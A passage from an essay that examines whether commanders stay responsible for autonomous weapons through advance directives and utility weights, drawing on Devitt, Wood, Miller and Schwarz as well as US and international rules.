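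The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and simulation experts. They would slow down the simulation of a fast system, such as a cyber defence, and speed up that of a long undersea patrol, so that people could work through each decision. The commander who signs must know the system intimately. Devitt suggests that more senior officers should understand the main points of every directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for each system's deployment.

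A directive covers a fixed period in which people cannot intervene. When contact resumes, the machine hands over its records, which planners can use to write the directive for the next operation. Devitt gives no rule for ending a directive early, but her scheme could support one, because the machine is supposed to compare what it finds with the data and scenarios in the directive. A force could add a rule that the machine's authority lapses if, for example, it meets forty vehicles where the planners expected four. Someone would also have to decide beforehand what the machine would do after that.

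Devitt's case study is Australia, which in 2019 described its controls on autonomous weapons to other governments. The controls start with legal foundations and design, continue through testing, training and strategic guidance, and end with the decisions to deploy and use a weapon. She shows that a directive could draw on each stage, and argues that commanders should be involved from the design stage on. Australia has not adopted the idea, so the case study shows only that a directive could fit into existing procedures.

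Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that a large body of evidence does not link them to better outcomes. Patients' choices near death change quickly with their condition, and no conversation covers every combination of illness and treatment. Devitt answers that people can restrict what a machine does, so it may be possible to plan acceptably for a few of its functions. That is plausible for her least controversial examples, such as robots that search tunnels for trapped miners or torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

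A daughter or a doctor can also interpret a patient's directive, deciding what the patient's wishes mean for a particular infection, but a control directive goes to a machine, and nobody interprets it when the situation arises. Patients also make choices about their own lives, whereas commanders make them about other people's. Devitt considers the objection that a commander does not risk her own body, and replies that she risks legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. These risks are a reason to expect her to take the document seriously, but they give the villagers, who did not sign it, no reason to accept her choice on their behalf.

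For Devitt, the signature is sufficient only if the commander chooses freely, knows the relevant facts and is capable of the task. If her staff give her only part of the information because they want a particular answer, she is not fully responsible for what follows. An inquiry would therefore have to examine how she came to sign.

### Extending a person's will

Some opponents of autonomous weapons want a person to control every individual attack. Wood (2026), a philosopher, argues that this is effectively a ban, because it would rule out every fully autonomous weapon by definition, along with anti-missile defences that few people object to. He argues that a person can control a weapon by limiting it before launch, even if nobody can contact it afterwards.

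Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible officer would keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. The officer could also restrict its fuel, its explosive power and the time before it switches itself off, and require several sensors to agree before it fires. Each limit removes possible outcomes. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks a person has to be in the policy loop but not the firing loop.

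Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has decided. If a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed, and the weapon destroys them, each vehicle was a target because he willed it. If the weapon hits a bulldozer he knew it might misidentify as a tank, he still controlled the weapon, though he may have been wrong to use it.

A "will-offloading" machine takes over part of the deciding. Wood's example is software that recommends targets to an officer, who approves them out of deference. The officer still gives the order, but the recommendation has already shaped how he thinks about the target. On this view, a person may have less control over a target list he approves line by line than over a weapon he can no longer stop. Wood adds that good design and training can keep such software from having this effect, and that he has only begun to work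 out the distinction.

Wood does not discuss utility functions, and they do not all fall on the same side of his distinction. A commander who works out her own weights for a gun that will defend one harbour for one night seems to extend her will. She has chosen the place, the hours and the kind of target, and she can predict roughly what the gun will do.

A function that leaves the choice of targets open is harder to classify. A commander who orders a weapon to destroy every tank in a grid square knows that it is not meant to attack lorries. If she instead gives it a function that scores 100 points for a tank, 10 for a lorry and −500 for a dead bystander, it may attack lorries whenever it has missiles to spare. She chose the scores, but she may never have considered whether she wanted the lorry drivers dead.

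How the weights were chosen also matters. One officer may spend a week testing her numbers against hard cases. Another may sign a table that software has compiled from data or from his earlier answers, because it looks reasonable and the mission starts in an hour. He has then deferred to a machine in much the way that Wood describes, only earlier. Even if both officers signed identical weights, only the first would have made the judgement herself, and their signatures would not show the difference.

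### Attacks the commander did not expect

Wood's account requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. Critics doubt that a commander can foresee what her weights will lead to. Wood replies that nobody can predict where each fragment of a grenade will land, but the soldier who throws it still controls the grenade. The comparison works for random effects around a point that a person has chosen, but with a utility function the machine may choose the point. A commander whose machine compares a thousand plans may not know whether it will attack the depot in front of her or a bridge in the next valley.

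Limits on area, time and targets reduce this uncertainty, and her staff could measure what remains by showing her 50 simulated situations and asking her to predict the machine's choice in each. Suppose she is right 47 times for the harbour gun but only 30 times for a machine that searches a whole province. The second machine would then surprise her in two cases out of five, although she had written every weight herself.

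A choice that surprises the commander may still be her own. Talented subordinates often surprise their commander, who approves once she hears their reasons. If she would also endorse the machine's unexpected choices after studying them, the weights have captured some of her judgement. But a subordinate makes his own decision and can answer for it, which the machine cannot do, so if she would not recognise the machine's choice as hers in any sense, nobody made it.

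Miller (2025), also a philosopher, denies that unpredictability removes moral responsibility. Politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, may behave unpredictably are responsible for the unjust harm it causes. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. Miller treats control as a matter of degree. A weapon that cannot learn during its mission, carries a small charge, has a short range and operates in an area that civilians left long ago may be predictable enough. He adds that the stakes matter, with Ukraine's fight for survival as a possible example.

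The comparison with the dog's owner is a good reply to anyone who claims that nobody would be to blame. But the commander, like the owner, would be to blame for taking a risk. She would be to blame whether or not the attack reflected her judgement, and just as much to blame if she had sent out a machine with random weights.

Miller doesn't think it is enough that someone can be blamed. He concludes that armed forces should not have weapons that nobody can override, though he accepts some weapons with an override under restrictive conditions, because machines can't recognise moral facts and can only follow physical stand-ins for them. A machine might, for instance, fire only at armed figures in light blue uniforms with nobody else close by. Its choices then rest on the moral judgements of the few people who programmed and deployed it. DeWees and colleagues would regard that as the purpose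 of their scheme, but Miller worries that the stand-in and the judgement will diverge in some situation where nobody can intervene.

He finds it very hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override when they could include one. This is persuasive for most missions, because an override barely reduces the weapon's effectiveness. But when a missile is nine seconds away, an override would meet his rule only formally, since a person would have too little time to judge whether to use it.

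### What calculation does to the person who decides

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people remain in charge of such machines in the way Wood supposes. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she draws on the same theory of responsibility as he does, that of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for what they do when the process that leads to the act responds to reasons and is their own. Wood thinks that even a thermostat can be part of such a process, because it carries out the wishes of whoever set it. Schwarz stresses that the theory requires people to see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the likely results, and be free from undue influence.

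Schwarz thinks that people who work inside AI weapons systems seldom meet these conditions. Screens and software influence what they notice and which options they consider. She cites research in which people working with computers rely on quick, automatic thinking and trust the computer's answers too readily, especially under time pressure. This evidence partly favours advance decisions, since a commander who sets her values a week early can think slowly. But the software she uses to enter her values may still influence her through the options it offers and the answers it suggests.

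Schwarz's argument about mercy is harder to answer. People can forgive an enemy or act on pity when no plan called for it, and Schwarz thinks no machine can. A soldier guarding a bridge may let a frightened deserter cross. A commander who set her weights days ago cannot relent towards a man she has never seen. She could add a weight for people who seem to be running away, but that would apply a rule to a category rather than respond to him. The same lack of discretion would prevent some crimes, because a machine with fixed weights will not shoot the deserter in revenge for a friend. Whether it would prevent more crimes than acts of mercy depends on how the soldiers would have behaved.

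Schwarz, in *On the new demise of ethics*, objects to the calculation itself. She thinks philosophers and armed forces have learned from expected utility and game theory to treat ethics as an optimisation problem. In her view, this turns the people who may die into data and the person who decides into one more component that processes it. This abstraction separates killing from empathy and from the burden of having chosen it. She argues that those who decide to kill must "wrestle with the weight of responsibility" and tolerate the discomfort of a problem that has no solution. She also warns that once ethics consists of adjustable variables, whoever has power will adjust them. The order that reportedly raised the limits on civilian deaths in Gaza within hours fits that warning.

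Schwarz's essay interprets military culture but doesn't test whether using numbers dulls a commander's conscience, which is a factual question. An officer who has to write down how many bystanders' deaths a bridge is worth might feel the burden more than one who signs a vague order. But by her twentieth mission, she might just copy the table from the previous one. DeWees and colleagues want commanders to feel that burden and fear something like this copying.

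The objection also extends well beyond advance decisions, since it would apply to a planner with a spreadsheet and a month to think. Schwarz argues that armed forces should resist the demand for speed and scale and use violence as restrictively as possible. A government can follow that advice when it plans an offensive, but it has much less control over the pace of an attack on its own ships.

In her 2026 essay for Ethics & International Affairs, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz describes responsibility as a relation between people, which she thinks a record leaves out. The word "responsibility" comes from Latin words for pledging something in return, so it implies answering to someone. On her account, a responsible commander treats everyone her force affects as a human being, and neither legal compliance nor a log entry guarantees this. The standard is demanding,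 but it has a practical use. A commander would come closer to meeting it if she had to defend the weight assigned to bystanders at a public inquiry, with the families present.

### When several people set the numbers

The discussion so far has assumed that one commander chooses everything. Under TNO's division of powers, the legislature sets the ethical weights, the commander values the targets, and engineers build the machine. This creates what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it.

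In an invented example, the legislature deducts 50 points for each civilian death and the commander gives a command post 120 points. The engineers' software estimates a 90 percent chance of success and two deaths. The attack scores

0.9 × 120 − 2 × 50 = 8

A positive score means that the machine attacks. A modest change by any of the three would have prevented it:

| Who chooses differently | Change | Score | Result |
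|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 8 | Attack |
| Legislature | 55 points per death instead of 50 | −2 | No attack |
| Commander | 110 points for the post instead of 120 | −1 | No attack |
| Engineers | 80 percent chance of success instead of 90 | −4 | No attack |

Each choice was defensible, and the attack depended on all three. Each party can truthfully say that its number alone would not have led to the deaths.

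Miller answers with a theory of joint responsibility. He describes a soldier who reports a man apparently burying a bomb, analysts who confirm it from a drone's video, a commander who gives the order and an operator who fires. Each performs one part toward a shared end, so each is responsible for that part and, jointly with the others, for the killing. Sharing responsibility does not reduce it. An institution can also assign a formal duty to one of them, usually the commander, and Miller thinks redesigning such roles can close gaps in responsibility.

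The theory fits a drone crew better than a parliament. The crew members know about the man with the bomb and depend on one another to stop him. Legislators who voted for a weight in the utility function three years earlier know nothing about the command post, and some may have voted against the war. They share responsibility for the policy, but it is a stretch to say they took part in this attack.

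Assigning the formal duty to the commander makes clear whom a court should summon, but it may be unfair to her. Devitt insists that acts of war must be traceable to particular people, and contrasts this with an Australian plan to make companies liable for crashes while their software is driving a car. But Devitt also describes soldiers who take the blame for a system in which they have lost awareness and real choice. A commander could end up in that position if she signs for weights that a legislature imposed and estimates that she cannot check.

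Wood's question then has no simple answer either, because it is unclear whose will such a machine extends. A directive could reduce the problem by recording separately what each group contributed, as Devitt's sixth part begins to do. The commander would answer for the value assigned to the command post, the legislators for the weight given to a death, and the engineers for the estimates. Someone would still have to approve the combination after seeing the decisions it produces in realistic cases.

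### What current rules ask for

The main American rule is the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09. As Wood quotes it, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also be readily understandable to trained operators, report their status clearly, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

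Values set beforehand could satisfy this wording, which does not require the judgement to be made during the attack. The condition of understanding is harder to meet, because an operator can read twenty weights in a minute without knowing how the machine will act on them. A machine out of radio contact also cannot report its status, though a timer could still switch it off.

In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the department's definitions, because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon had already approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The revision foresees AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and accepts that the speed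 of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and a commander's utility function could be one way to do so. For now, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, a person is always involved in critical decisions and the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. A utility function set beforehand would not be enough to satisfy that policy.

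The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, concerned a different question. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred them from fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but argued that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough for them. Specifying a commander's judgement in advance would not meet this objection, because carefully chosen utility weights do not help if the model misreads the scene. It might meet the Pentagon's condition, as long as the resulting attacks were lawful.

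International law has no settled test yet for whether a decision made beforehand is still the commander's own. The November 2026 Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave government experts two years, in which they may recommend whether the resulting instrument should be a binding protocol, A News reports. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the conference's chair expects the new mandate to help determine which weapons states should ban and which they should regulate.

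Drafts from the talks give some idea of what a rule might contain. A 2025 text that Wood quotes would have required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. A recorded utility function does well on traceability, but it would fail the predictability condition more often than the others. The experts later dropped that condition, and Human Rights Watch complained about the change.

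The ICRC goes further and wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A gun that fires only at missiles approaching a harbour could comply using values set the night before, but a machine that scores enemy soldiers as targets could not, however carefully its commander had chosen the values.
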